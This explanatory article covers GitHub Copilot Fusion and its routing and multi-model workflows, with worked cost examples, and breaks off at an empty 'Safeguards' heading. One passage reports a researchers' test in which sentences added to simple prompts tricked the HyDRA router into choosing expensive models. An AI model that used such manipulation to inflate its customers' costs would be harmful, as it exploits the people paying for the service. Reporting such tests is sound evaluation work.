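# GitHub Copilot Fusion and the rise of pull requests started by AI agents

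## What GitHub announced on October 28, 2026, and the terms it uses

GitHub is the largest website for storing software and collaborating on it. Programmers keep each project in a repository, a folder with a record of every change to its files. The site opened in 2008, belongs to Microsoft, and had about 150 million users in May 2025. GitHub also sells Copilot, an assistant that uses AI models to write and change code. The company presents new products each autumn at Universe, a conference in San Francisco. GitHub's *September ‘25 enterprise roundup* (2025) called Universe the company's biggest event of the year.

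On October 28, 2026, the first day of its Universe conference, GitHub released Copilot Fusion, a system that chooses which AI model or models work on each coding task. The same day it published Octoverse, its annual report on activity on the site, which found that more than 40% of the pull requests in September began with an AI agent's draft. Much of the vocabulary needed to understand these announcements is older than AI coding.

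### How a change gets into a project

A web shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but a small bug makes customers who spend exactly $50 pay for delivery. The code is one character off because it tests whether the total is greater than 50 instead of greater than or equal to 50.

A programmer who fixes this by hand works on a copy of the project on her own computer. She corrects the line and adds a test, a few lines of code that check that a $50 order ships free. Then she makes a *commit*, a saved set of changes to the project's files with her name, the time and a short explanation attached. The commit exists only on her machine until she makes a *push*, which uploads one or more commits to GitHub. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 34.3 billion commits and 17.9 billion pushes in the twelve months to September 30, 2026, or about 1.9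 commits per push.

In many projects, a push automatically causes servers to run the project's tests, build the program and scan it for security faults. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes this routine as something developers now expect.

The fix is now on GitHub, but the shop still runs the old code, because the programmer pushed her commit to a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the main version. She now opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add her changes to the main version, which other people can review first. It is called that because she is asking the project's owners to pull her changes into their code. The pull request has its own page, which shows the old and new lines, her description and the test results. A colleague reads it and can comment on a single line, approve all the changes, or ask for more changes.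 If he remembers that the shop's mobile app has its own copy of the rule with the same mistake, she corrects that too, commits and pushes again, and the pull request updates. Once he is satisfied, someone with permission to change the main version accepts the pull request. This step is called the *merge*, and the shop's next release will contain the fix. The owners can also reject a pull request and close it.

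With a coding agent, the change passes through the same stages. A person writes, "Customers pay for shipping on orders of exactly $50. Fix this and add a test." If the person assigns the job to Copilot's cloud agent, the agent starts a temporary computer on GitHub's servers, copies the repository onto it, searches for the shipping code, edits the line, writes the test and runs it. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model and the agent tries again. The agent opens a draft pull request, pushes commits as it works, and tags the person for review at the end.

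So the person describes the problem at the start, then reads the change at the end and decides whether to accept it. The review is harder, because an agent might correct the comparison but miss the second copy of the rule in the mobile app, and every test would still pass. The colleague in the example caught that because he knew the shop.

Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that an agent's pull request must still go through the same review and merge process as any other. A person may not read every change, however, because each project decides whether a merge needs someone's approval, and agents now work in the later stages of the process too. In its weekly release notes of September 4, GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of Agent Merge, which prepares a pull request for merging by resolving the reviewers' comments.

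The agent also doesn't always open the pull request. Many agents run on the programmer's own computer, where she may let the agent write the code, then push it and open the pull request herself. GitHub describes its count as pull requests that started with an agent's first draft, which could include such cases, but the word "opened" in Rojas's headline excludes them.

### Model, token, harness and agent

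An AI model of the kind Copilot uses is a very large mathematical function that its makers have fitted to enormous amounts of text and code. It takes in text and continues it one *token* at a time. A token is the unit of text that models take in and produce, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies charge for the use of their models by the token. The faulty line in the shop's code would be perhaps a dozen tokens.

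A model only produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or run a test. That software is the *harness*, which gives the model tools, context and limits. For the shipping bug, the harness sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools, such as searching the files, editing a file or running a command. The model then outputs a tool request in an agreed format, such as a search for the word "shipping". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record so far, and sends the whole record back to the model. The next request may be to open the file that the search found, and the one after that to edit it. This continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool request, or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A *coding agent* is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit them and run commands until a task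 is done.

The loop also explains why agents use so many tokens. A model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness has to send the growing record every time. If a job takes 50 calls and the record averages 40,000 tokens, the model reads two million tokens, though it may change only a few lines. Measured figures can be higher. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counted 7.2 million tokens per task when it ran Fusion at its top setting on a set of coding tasks, according to Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*.

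Since the harness and the model exchange only text, a company can change the model and keep everything else. For example, users who delegate a task to Copilot's cloud agent can pick the model that will do the work, according to GitHub's *Updates to available models in Copilot on web*. GitHub also releases the harness as a separate product. The September 4 notes list "the GitHub Copilot harness" as newly available in JetBrains, a family of code editors, and list two new models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as separate items. A model can also run in more than one harness. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 runs inside Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and is also one of the models that Fusion can call. The results may differ because two harnesses may give the same model different tools, instructions and context.

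Models differ in skill, speed and price, so someone has to choose among them, and the menu keeps changing. In the weeks after Universe, Copilot added Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen from Google, and MAI Code 2 Flash from Microsoft, according to the release summaries that accompany GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*. Fusion is listed in the same menu, but Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, told Franzen that it is "an orchestration engine at runtime" rather than a model. It picks among other companies' models, and sometimes combines them, while a task is under way.

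### Copilot from 2021 to 2026

Copilot began as autocomplete. GitHub introduced it in June 2021 as an add-on for code editors that suggested the rest of a line or function as the programmer typed, using OpenAI's Codex model. In GitHub's own test on Python functions, it wrote a correct function body on the first try 43% of the time, and within ten tries 57% of the time. Paid subscriptions followed in June 2022, and in November 2023 the chat version, where programmers could ask questions in ordinary language, moved to OpenAI's GPT-4. All the models came from OpenAI until 2024, when GitHub announced at Universe that it would add Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 2025 Copilot went from suggesting code to carrying out tasks. Agent mode, released in February, let it edit files and run commands on the user's computer while the user watched. The cloud agent, released in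 May, worked on a whole task without supervision and then opened a pull request. By the middle of 2026 GitHub expected people to run several agents at once, and at Microsoft's Build conference it introduced the Copilot app, a desktop program for directing them. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) describes the app as a dedicated workspace for parallel sessions.

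### The announcements at Universe

Fusion was the main product news. In its October 28 release note, GitHub (2026) declared it "generally available", meaning it had left its trial phase, and offered it on every Copilot plan. Fusion combines Copilot's existing automatic model selection with Project HydraFusion, a research preview in which several models worked on one task.

For large companies, the change in how they buy Copilot may matter as much. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* that customers of GitHub Enterprise, the edition for big organizations, can now use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription and pay instead for the AI credits they use. An AI credit, GitHub's billing unit for Copilot, is worth one US cent. For now, customers have to set up this arrangement through GitHub's sales team. GitHub also updated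 the Copilot app and several other tools so that, for instance, a session with a cloud agent can move from the app to the code editor, the command line or the web.

The 40% figure comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). In September, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March. Over the same period, these rose from 17% to more than 40% of all pull requests.

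Microsoft executives made much of the public case for the announcements. Jay Parikh, who wrote the main one, is executive vice president of CoreAI, the Microsoft division that runs its AI platform and developer tools. In *GitHub Universe 2026*, Parikh (2026) set out a vision of GitHub as an end-to-end system for delivering software. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promoted Fusion in a LinkedIn post. Rodriguez, who explained to the press how Fusion works, was the only one of the three who held a post at GitHub. At the conference, Parikh offered a standard for judging the new tools: "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." The Octoverse totals cannot be used to test GitHub against that standard, because they count activity on the site, as EconoTimes observes, and do not measure whether the resulting software is good or useful.

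The 40% figure is for September, so Fusion's launch on October 28 could not have caused it, although Constantin's headline mentions them together and could give that impression. At most, Fusion's research preview could have contributed.

The two also differ in scope. Fusion is a feature of Copilot, while the 40% covers every agent whose work GitHub can detect, and many of the agents on GitHub come from other companies. In its *November ‘25 enterprise roundup* (2025), GitHub promised Copilot's paying customers agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI under the name Agent HQ. If every Copilot user switched to Claude Code tomorrow, the share of agent-started pull requests could stay the same while Fusion use fell to zero. Fusion use can also grow without adding pull requests to the count, as when a programmer asks it to explain an old function.

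The main connection between Fusion and the rise of pull requests started by AI agents is money. Every draft an agent writes costs tokens, and GitHub argues that Fusion will make each finished task cheaper by choosing models better.

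## How Copilot Fusion chooses a model for a task

*HyDRA* (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by six Microsoft researchers, estimates that the most capable AI models cost 10 to 50 times as much per request as the lightest ones. A company that sends every request to the best model pays that premium even when a cheap model could have done the work. Fusion's savings depend on good *routing*, the choice of which model and workflow to use for each request.

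Users can also choose a model themselves with Copilot's manual model picker. Models use AI credits at different rates, as GitHub warns in its instructions for the picker, so forgetting to change the setting can be expensive. In a testimonial that GitHub published with Fusion, Hari Pokhrel, an engineer at AT&T, recalled that developers would pick a powerful model for a complex task and forget to switch back for everyday work.

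Copilot Fusion uses both *routing* and *orchestration*. A router chooses a model for each request. It may itself be a small AI model, but it doesn't write the code. In orchestration, several models work on the same task in set roles, for example with one drafting and another reviewing.

### Auto model selection and Project HydraFusion

Fusion's routing grew out of a feature called auto model selection ("auto"). GitHub's *Auto model selection for Copilot in VS Code in public preview* (2025) introduced it that September in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. At first, auto chose among GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Claude Sonnet based only on which were available. This helped users avoid rate limits, the caps on how often they can call a model. Auto still worked this way when GitHub (2025) released it on all Copilot plans in December, so a programmer with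 a hard bug could get a light model because it had spare capacity.

On May 20, 2026, GitHub added an assessment of the task itself to auto model selection in VS Code (GitHub, *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code*, 2026). GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* describes one system that tracks the models' health and availability and another that evaluates the task's complexity. In June, GitHub extended auto to the website and the mobile app, with complexity as one of the criteria for choosing a model (GitHub, *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users*, 2026). By July, task-based routing had also reached Copilot CLI, which runs in a command-line terminal (GitHub, *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task*, 2026). Some routing by task began before the May announcement. Garg and colleagues describe an earlier router, in use from early 2026,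 that only chose between a strong model and a weak one.

Auto always matched a task to a single model. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* (2026), published on September 4, presented a research preview that could draw up a plan using several models. Mitchell's *GitHub launches HydraFusion preview for Copilot coding* (2026) reported that customers on any Copilot plan could try it in the command line by turning on an experimental setting. Fusion replaced both auto and HydraFusion on October 28. GitHub automatically moved people who had enabled auto, HydraFusion or a variant called HydraFusion Max to the "corresponding" effort level of Fusion.

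### From a prompt to a choice

Fusion chooses among the models that the customer's administrators allow for each prompt, giving priority to some based on the effort level the user has set. Standard selects one model per task, while High and Max can bring in others, according to *GitHub Copilot Fusion* (Thornton, 2026), an engineer's summary of GitHub's documentation with impressions from daily use.

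The system then scores how much the prompt needs each of four skills: reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use. Fixing the web shop that charges for shipping on orders of exactly $50 takes almost no new code. Finding the faulty comparison takes some debugging, and the agent has to use tools to search the files and run the tests. A request to design a new payment system would need much more reasoning and code generation.

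HydraFusion used these scores to choose what GitHub calls "the least complex workflow expected to meet its needs", and added model calls only when they were likely to improve the result. The simplest of the three workflows uses one model. In another, a check decides whether a stronger model should take over from a cheap one. In the other, a second model reviews a draft. GitHub gives no figure for the quality a workflow has to reach. Before any model started, HydraFusion also checked that the workflow was valid, its models were available and it had a fallback.

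Fusion may use a single model even at a high effort level. In the screenshot that accompanies GitHub's November update, a user has chosen High and asked for a web page that shows the weather in New York, and Fusion uses only one model.

### How the router behind auto scores a request

The HyDRA paper gives the fullest account of the scoring step. It describes the router that handles all of auto's traffic in VS Code's chat. Earlier routers include FrugalGPT (2023), which passed a question through a series of models and checked the answers along the way, and RouteLLM (2024), which was trained on people's preferences between models' answers to choose between a strong model and a weak one. Garg and colleagues object that such routers learn about particular models, so developers have to retrain them whenever a model is added or removed.

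HyDRA avoids this by splitting the decision into two parts. First, a small language model with 149 million parameters estimates what a request needs. It reads up to 512 tokens, including the user's current message and seven simple signals, such as whether the message contains code or an error, and gives each of the four skills a score between 0 and 1. Second, a file lists the price of every available model and its capability in each skill. The researchers calculate these capabilities from public benchmark results. An engineer adds a model by editing the file.

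The router compares the two sets of scores by computing each model's shortfall:

shortfall = sum over the four skills of weight × max(0, requirement − capability)

Suppose all weights are 1 and the shipping bug scores 0.2 for reasoning, 0.1 for code generation, 0.5 for debugging and 0.2 for tool use. A cheap model has capabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. It falls short only in debugging, by 0.1, and its surplus in reasoning can't make up for that. The router accepts every model whose shortfall is at or below a threshold, then picks the cheapest one that is working normally. With a threshold of 0.05, the router rejects the cheap model and picks a more expensive one, while with 0.20 it accepts the cheap model. The operator can raise the threshold to save money in exchange for lower quality.

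To train the scoring model, the researchers used 50,159 requests from Copilot users who had agreed to share their data. A cheap model, GPT-5.4-mini, and a strong one, GPT-5.3-Codex, each answered every request. A third model graded both answers from 1 to 5 in each skill, then graded them again in the opposite order so that position wouldn't affect the result. The requirement score is the strong model's lead divided by 5, or zero if it had none. The score therefore measures how much the stronger model helped rather than how hard the task was, so a task that both models fail equally badly scores zero.

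This method works best for requests that make sense on their own, which were only about 34% of the total. Most of the others depended on files in the user's project. The researchers could reconstruct some of these from public repositories, which raised the share of requests they could compare to about 45% of the total. For the rest, they assumed that the task required 0.8 in every skill, which favors strong models.

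### How well HyDRA works

The paper's main result comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other issues from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the pool, solved 74.2% when it handled every task. HyDRA solved 74.0% at 54.1% lower cost. GPT-5.3-Codex, also handling every task, solved 73.4% at 57.3% lower cost. On this benchmark, a customer who always used GPT-5.3-Codex would have saved slightly more than one who switched models with HyDRA, and solved three fewer of the 500 tasks.

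The second test used 8,040 real Copilot requests in 16 languages. Garg and colleagues compared each router with an ideal one that always picks the cheapest model able to do the job. At one setting, HyDRA achieved 80.6% of the ideal router's successes and cost 37.5% less than Sonnet. GPT-5.3-Codex alone reached 83.4% with savings of 9.9%, and GPT-5.4-mini alone reached 77.4% with savings of 70.3%. The paper doesn't compare HyDRA with random routing, but these figures make it possible to do so. Sending a random 53% of requests to GPT-5.3-Codex and the rest to GPT-5.4-mini would also average about 80.6% and save about 38%. At a setting that saves more money, HyDRA beats random routing by about 0.3 points for the same savings. HyDRA's scores seem to add little information on this test set, although the grades come from an AI judge and are themselves noisy.

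GitHub compared HyDRA with the previous version of auto in a 14-day trial with close to a million users on each side. With HyDRA, the median time to complete a response fell by 6.4%, errors per turn by 17.7% and the cost of each request by 2.3%. People also sent more requests, so the total cost stayed about the same. The paper estimates that HyDRA saves 7% to 20% compared with using the flagship model for everything. The reported measures cover speed, reliability, engagement and cost, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the code was correct.

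The researchers also had people rate 3,819 requests for the same four skills. HyDRA's scores agreed with these ratings better than an AI judge's did, except for tool use, where agreement was no better than chance. This is a problem because tool use carries the largest weight in the shortfall formula. Garg and colleagues argue that HyDRA underestimates tool use by a fairly constant amount, mainly in languages other than English, and that calibrating the models' capabilities to the same scale cancels most of the error. They still suggest giving tool use less weight until they fix the underestimate.

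HydraFusion probably uses HyDRA, though this is an inference because GitHub's post on HydraFusion doesn't cite the HyDRA paper. The two have similar names and the same four skills, and three of the five people GitHub lists as HydraFusion's team, Aashna Garg, Siddharth Singha Roy and Shengyu Fu, also co-wrote the paper. The documented connection is through auto. Garg and colleagues state that HyDRA serves auto in VS Code's chat, and GitHub states that Fusion incorporates auto's model selection. GitHub hasn't specified whether Fusion uses the version of HyDRA in the paper.

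### How GitHub built the decision policy

HydraFusion decides whether a request needs one model or two with a decision policy, a set of rules that turns the scores into a workflow. For example, a rule could have a second model review the draft whenever the debugging score exceeds 0.6. The limit could also be 0.7, or the rule could require a high reasoning score as well. With four skills and three workflows, there are far too many combinations to test them all.

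GitHub searched for a good policy with *beam search*, a method that builds a solution step by step and keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates after each step. With a beam of three, engineers would test many possible first rules and keep the best three. They would then extend each of those with every possible second rule, test the results, and again keep the best three. This is much faster than testing every combination of rules, and less likely to miss a good policy than keeping only one candidate at each step. But it can still discard a candidate that does poorly early on and would have become the best with the right later rules, so GitHub overstates the result when it calls the policy "optimal".

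GitHub measured each candidate's quality, cost and failures against a baseline that stayed the same throughout the search, so that a change in the baseline could not be mistaken for an improvement. The tests came from the benchmarks DeepSWE and TerminalBench 2.1, and from CheckpointBench, which GitHub made from real Copilot sessions. Each CheckpointBench session is tied to a public repository at a particular commit, so engineers can replay it under the same conditions. Two faults in the test software produced invalid runs, which GitHub excluded.

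GitHub's published results for the preview come from its best configuration, tested on the same three benchmarks it had used to refine the policy. A policy tuned on a set of tasks will usually do better on those tasks than on new ones. Using three benchmarks reduces this problem, since a trick that works on one may fail on another, but doesn't remove it. GitHub acknowledged that the results were specific to the test conditions and said the preview would show how well they carried over to real work. According to the launch note for Fusion, GitHub had improved HydraFusion's performance by October, but the note doesn't explain how the policy changed.

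### Effort levels and the models behind them

At launch, GitHub described the three effort levels but did not list the models in each. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) named four models in the pool: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. It indicated that there were others. On November 17, GitHub (2026) added one model to each level.

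| Effort level | Models it prefers | Models per task | Added November 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Versatile models for everyday coding | One | MAI-Code-2 (Microsoft) |
| High | Capable models for challenging tasks | One or more | GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) |
| Max | The most capable models, for the most demanding tasks | One or more | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) |

Sonnet 5.5 therefore appears both in the pool at launch and among November's additions. Artificial Analysis listed the models for Fusion as a whole, although it ran its tests only at Max. Most likely Sonnet 5.5 was already available at Standard or High in October and GitHub extended it to Max in November, though neither company states this outright.

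A model can be in Copilot's menu without being in Fusion's pool. On the day of the November update, GitHub also released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in Copilot but didn't list them as additions to Fusion. Administrators at large customers can see which models Fusion picks from. Other users can see afterwards which models Fusion used for their task. Thornton notes that in the Copilot app, the list appears when the user hovers over the effort label below a response.

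### Long sessions

A router that always chose the best model for the next step could cost more than no router, because the harness resends the record of the session with every call and a new model has to read all of it at full price. Companies that run models cache the part a model has already processed and, according to Garg and colleagues, charge 90% less for reading it again, but a different model can't use that cache.

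Take a record of 40,000 tokens. At the discounted rate, the current model reads it for the price of 4,000 new tokens. Switching to a model that costs a fifth as much means paying the equivalent of 8,000 tokens for the first call, twice as much as staying. After that each call costs only 800, so the switch pays for itself by the third call if the cheaper model can do the rest of the work. If the router changes its mind after one or two calls, the customer has paid extra for nothing. (This leaves out the text that the models write and the growth of the record.)

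HyDRA picks a model at the start of a conversation and chooses again only after compaction, when a summary replaces the long record and the old cache is of little use anyway. The drawback is that a light model chosen for a simple opening question stays in use until then, even if the conversation turns into a difficult repair.

Some programmers complained online about this behavior when GitHub presented HydraFusion. One who used auto in the command line said it changed models only at the start of a session or after compaction, and another found auto practically unusable. HydraFusion did not yet solve the problem for long sessions, as GitHub recommended it mainly for tasks that fit in a single prompt and promised to work on longer tasks next.

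Fusion can choose a different workflow for each prompt, so a follow-up question no longer has to use the same workflow as the first. According to Thornton, who cites GitHub's guidance, Fusion also tries to keep the same model in the main conversation and gives the assisting models the context they need. This lets it bring in a reviewer for a difficult step without discarding the main model's cache. GitHub's launch note includes no separate results for long sessions, so it's hard to judge how much this helps.

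### Sub-agents and tasks that look easy

A coding agent may hand part of its job to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own instructions and record. One sub-agent might search the project for every use of a function while another writes tests. These jobs often differ in difficulty, and a sub-agent starts with a short record, so giving it a different model wastes little cache. The programmer who criticized auto's behavior in long sessions also complained that it did no routing for sub-agents, although most of his kind of work now relied on them. Garg and colleagues plan to add separate predictions for sub-agents. GitHub's Fusion notes from October 28 and November 17 don't mention sub-agents.

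Tasks that look easy but are hard are a problem for any router that decides before the work begins. In the web shop, the instruction to fix shipping for orders of exactly $50 is short and sounds trivial, but the mobile app has a separate copy of the rule in the project's files, which HyDRA doesn't read. Garg and colleagues examined the 50 cases in which HyDRA's choice had reduced quality the most. They attributed 35% to such hidden complexity, 40% to ambiguous requests, and the rest to errors in the training labels.

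Giving the router more text didn't help much. A version that read 2,048 tokens instead of 512 was no better at choosing a model and took almost six times as long. In a small test of 239 requests, adding the full conversation made the results slightly worse.

The router can also misclassify an easy task as hard. On SWE-bench Verified, at the setting with 54.1% savings, a cheaper model would also have solved the problem in about 70% of cases. Users can cause this error on purpose. The researchers took 50 simple requests and added a sentence to each claiming that the task needed deep reasoning, complex debugging and advanced tool use. HyDRA then sent 12% of them to a top model, and the average cost rose to about 3.5 times the original.

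At High and Max, Fusion can let a cheap model try a task first and then choose a model based on the draft, which can help when a task is harder than it looks. At Standard, it commits to one model before any model has opened the files.

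## How Copilot Fusion combines several models on one task

At the High and Max effort levels, Fusion chooses among three workflows, which GitHub calls single, cascade and critique. Fusion could use any of them for the web shop's shipping bug. The mobile app still has its own copy of the faulty rule, and the user's instruction doesn't mention it.

### Single: one model does the whole job

In the single workflow, one model works through the task with its tools, as any coding agent does. Rodriguez told Franzen that in this mode "we just go directly into the model that we believe is the best".

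That model also decides when the job is done, and no other model reads the result. If it misses the app's copy of the rule, it will report the bug as fixed even though customers who order through the app still pay for shipping.

### Cascade: a cheap draft, a judge and sometimes a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model gets the same instruction and tools and produces a complete draft. A second model, the judge, then either accepts the draft as the answer or escalates the task to a stronger model.

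In a diagram in its launch note, GitHub labels the stronger model the "repair model" but describes its output as a "fresh-start answer", so the model apparently works from the original request instead of patching the draft. That costs more, because the stronger model has to search the project again, but it avoids inheriting the draft's assumptions. A model told to improve the website fix might never look outside the website, while one that starts from the user's instruction may search the whole repository for the $50 limit and find both copies.

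The judge is the weak point, and GitHub hasn't explained what it reads or how it decides. In HydraFusion, review steps ran without tools. If the judge is one of those steps, it can't run the tests or search the app's files and has to rely on what the system shows it, so a one-character correction with a passing test would look good.

### What a cascade costs

Let *c* be the cost of the cheap draft, *j* the cost of judging it, *s* the cost of the strong model and *a* the share of drafts that the judge accepts. Every task pays for a draft and a judgment. The share that the judge rejects, 1 − *a*, also pays for the strong model:

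expected cost = c + j + (1 − a)s

Sending everything to the strong model costs *s*, so the cascade is cheaper only if the acceptance rate *a* exceeds (*c* + *j*)/*s*.

With invented costs of c = 2, j = 0.2 and s = 10, the cascade saves money when the judge accepts more than 22% of drafts. Suppose the cheap model is right on 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the right drafts and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts right drafts on 54% of all tasks and wrong drafts on 8%. The remaining 38% of tasks go to the strong model, so the average cost is 2.2 + 3.8 = 6.0. If the strong model solves half of those, the cascade solves 54% + 19% = 73% of all tasks.

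In a variation of this example, a more lenient judge accepts 60% of the wrong drafts instead of 20%, and everything else stays the same. For comparison, we assume that the strong model working alone would solve every task on which the judge correctly accepts the draft, and half of the other tasks.

| | Cascade with the careful judge | Cascade with the lenient judge | Strong model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
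| Average cost per task | 6.0 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| Tasks solved | 73% | 65% | 77% |
| Tasks where the judge accepts a wrong draft | 8% | 24% | None |
| Cost per solved task | 8.2 | 6.8 | 13.0 |

The careful judge cuts cost by 40% and lowers quality by 4 points, a trade many customers would accept. The lenient judge cuts cost by 56% but lowers quality by 12 points. It also has the lowest cost per solved task, so a company that tracked only that number would keep loosening the judge. Three times as many wrong drafts would then reach users as finished work, and cost per solved task doesn't include the time people spend finding and fixing them.

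A judge can also be too strict. Even the careful judge rejects correct drafts on 6% of tasks, which adds 0.6 to the average cost, and the strong model may then get those tasks wrong.

An escalated task goes through all three steps and costs 12.2, which is 22% more than sending it straight to the strong model, and the user waits for both attempts. GitHub bills for each model Fusion uses, so the customer pays for the rejected draft. A cascade therefore makes sense for tasks that the cheap model has a fair chance of solving, but wastes money on those it will almost certainly fail. A cascade also needs a large price gap between the two models. If the cheap draft cost 7 instead of 2, the judge would have to accept more than 72% of drafts before the cascade saved anything.

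### Critique: one model drafts, another reviews

In the critique workflow, one model, the drafter, writes a draft, and a second model, the critic, reads it and either approves it or requests a revision. If the critic requests a revision, the drafter receives the objections and makes the changes itself. GitHub (2026) said in September that HydraFusion's critic came from a different model family than the drafter, and that the drafter revised once.

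For the shipping bug, Claude Sonnet 5.5 might write the draft and GPT-6 Astra review it. The critic has no tools, so it can't search for the second copy of the rule, but its review can include a question about whether the same limit appears elsewhere in the project. The drafter does have tools, and a search would lead it to the app's code. If the review doesn't include that question, the critique fails in the same way as the single workflow. GitHub describes no further review after the revision, so a mistake the drafter makes while fixing the app would also get through.

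The reviewer can be a more expensive model than the drafter without raising the bill much. Rodriguez described critique to Franzen as a way to bring more capable models into the review without paying for them at every stage. Take again a job of 50 calls and two million tokens, with a record that grows steadily to 80,000. With the discount for cached text, the drafter's reading costs as much as about 270,000 tokens at full price. Suppose the critic costs five times as much per token and needs only the instruction and the change, 10,000 tokens in all. Its reading adds the equivalent of 50,000 of the drafter's tokens, less than a fifth. If the expensive model did the whole job, the bill would be five times as high. (These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the text that the models write and the cost of a revision.)

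Thornton, summarizing GitHub's documentation, describes several models that critique the draft independently before the drafting model revises it with their combined feedback. The launch note mentions only one reviewer. Fusion may use one reviewer or several, and each additional reviewer adds to the cost.

The pattern comes from Rubber Duck, an earlier feature of Copilot CLI named after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a rubber duck to find their own mistakes. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review*, Copilot runs it automatically after drafting a plan, after a complex implementation, and after writing tests but before running them. An agent stuck in a loop can also call it, as can the user. Rubber Duck can flag a bad plan before the agent has written any code, whereas Fusion's critic, as GitHub describes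 it, reviews a draft that already exists, when changing direction takes more work.

GitHub designed the agent to call Rubber Duck sparingly, and first enabled it for users whose main model was a Claude model. In evaluations GitHub reported when it introduced the feature, Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the more expensive Claude Opus. This is good evidence that a reviewer helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using another company's model, because the comparison is with Sonnet working without a reviewer.

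### Should the critic come from another maker?

The argument for using a critic from another company is that models with similar training make similar mistakes. If Claude Sonnet overlooks the app because it has learned to treat such bugs as local, another Claude model may overlook it too. The counterargument is that a reviewer mainly needs a fresh start, so that the 50 calls leading to the draft don't bias it toward that draft. In that case, a second copy of the same model would do nearly as well.

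*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), by Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues at Isotopes AI, argues for combining models from different providers. It describes the company's financial analysis system, which has more than 50 specialized agents. A planner first writes down the criteria for success, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run the code. Critics check the results against the criteria and can send the work back as often as necessary. The critics and the agents that write the code run on models from different providers.

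The paper covers 522 customer sessions. Critics accepted the first attempt in 130 of them, or 24.9%. In 344 of the other 392, the work passed after code or chart critics had sent it back. Another 7 succeeded because of a final critic, and users rejected the remaining 41, or 7.9% of all sessions. Repeated attempts used 38.6% of the credits customers spent on the 392 sessions.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that the critics reduced the error rate from 75% to 7.9%. They count every objection as a real error, although they acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often the critics rejected correct work. They also count a result as correct if the user didn't reject it. The writers and critics in this system come from different providers by design, so there is no evidence from the sessions on whether critics from the same provider would have done worse.

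The paper also includes a small comparison on one task, matching nine invoices against an expense report to find a $40 discrepancy. A single agent found it in 6 of 10 trials, and the full system found it in 18 of 20. If both were equally accurate, the full system would lead by at least that much about 8% of the time by chance. The full system also differs from the single agent in its planning and repeated attempts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the critics alone.

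In another test, the researchers took five trials in which the single agent had found the right answer and asked it to verify its work. It changed three of the five answers to wrong ones. Because all five were correct to begin with, the test doesn't measure how many wrong answers a self-check would repair. The model also checked its work as a follow-up to its own answer, so the result is evidence against asking a model to reconsider, but not against giving the draft to a new copy of the same model.

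In an online discussion of HydraFusion, a member of the team behind the paper argued that critique needs models from more than one vendor, and cited separate tests in which two companies' models together did better than either company's alone. Another programmer replied that he used one copy of Claude Opus 5 to edit posts and another to decide which ones to publish. The second copy, which also received the results of a fact check, had rejected 27 of 187 posts. He concluded that what matters is that the reviewing model gets different input and has no text of its own to defend. But his example is an easy case, because the fact check gave the second copy a list of claims that the post must not make, and comparing a text with a list is simpler than noticing that a mobile app exists. He also didn't report how many bad posts got through.

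Better evidence for his side comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It tested a product that combines several answers to a question into one. OpenRouter (2026) found that combining Claude Opus 4.8 with itself scored 6.7 points higher than Opus 4.8 alone. OpenRouter attributed one quarter of the gain from combining models to their diversity, and most of it to the step that compares the answers and writes a new one. These proportions may not apply to Fusion, because its critic reads a single draft of a code change, while OpenRouter's product compares finished answers.

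Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite earlier studies that reported similar results. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved problems better when it played several characters working together than when it played only one, but weaker models did not show this improvement. Naik checked models' answers against each other on 78 cases, and precision rose from 73.1% with one model to 93.9% with two and 95.6% with three.

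A separate review probably helps a good deal, and using a critic from a different company than the drafter probably adds a smaller benefit. GitHub could measure that added benefit by keeping the drafter and the instructions the same and changing only the critic, using a new copy of the drafter in one run and an equally capable model from another company in the next. Its posts on HydraFusion and Fusion report no such test. But GitHub can easily provide a critic from another company, because Copilot already offers models from several.

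It's unclear whether Fusion still follows this rule. GitHub stated it for HydraFusion in September, but wrote in October only that "another model" reviews the draft. Artificial Analysis identified models from both Anthropic and OpenAI at launch, so Fusion could have used a critic from a different company than the model that wrote the draft. It can't do this for customers whose administrators allow only one company's models, and GitHub hasn't explained what Fusion does in that case.

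### Safeguards

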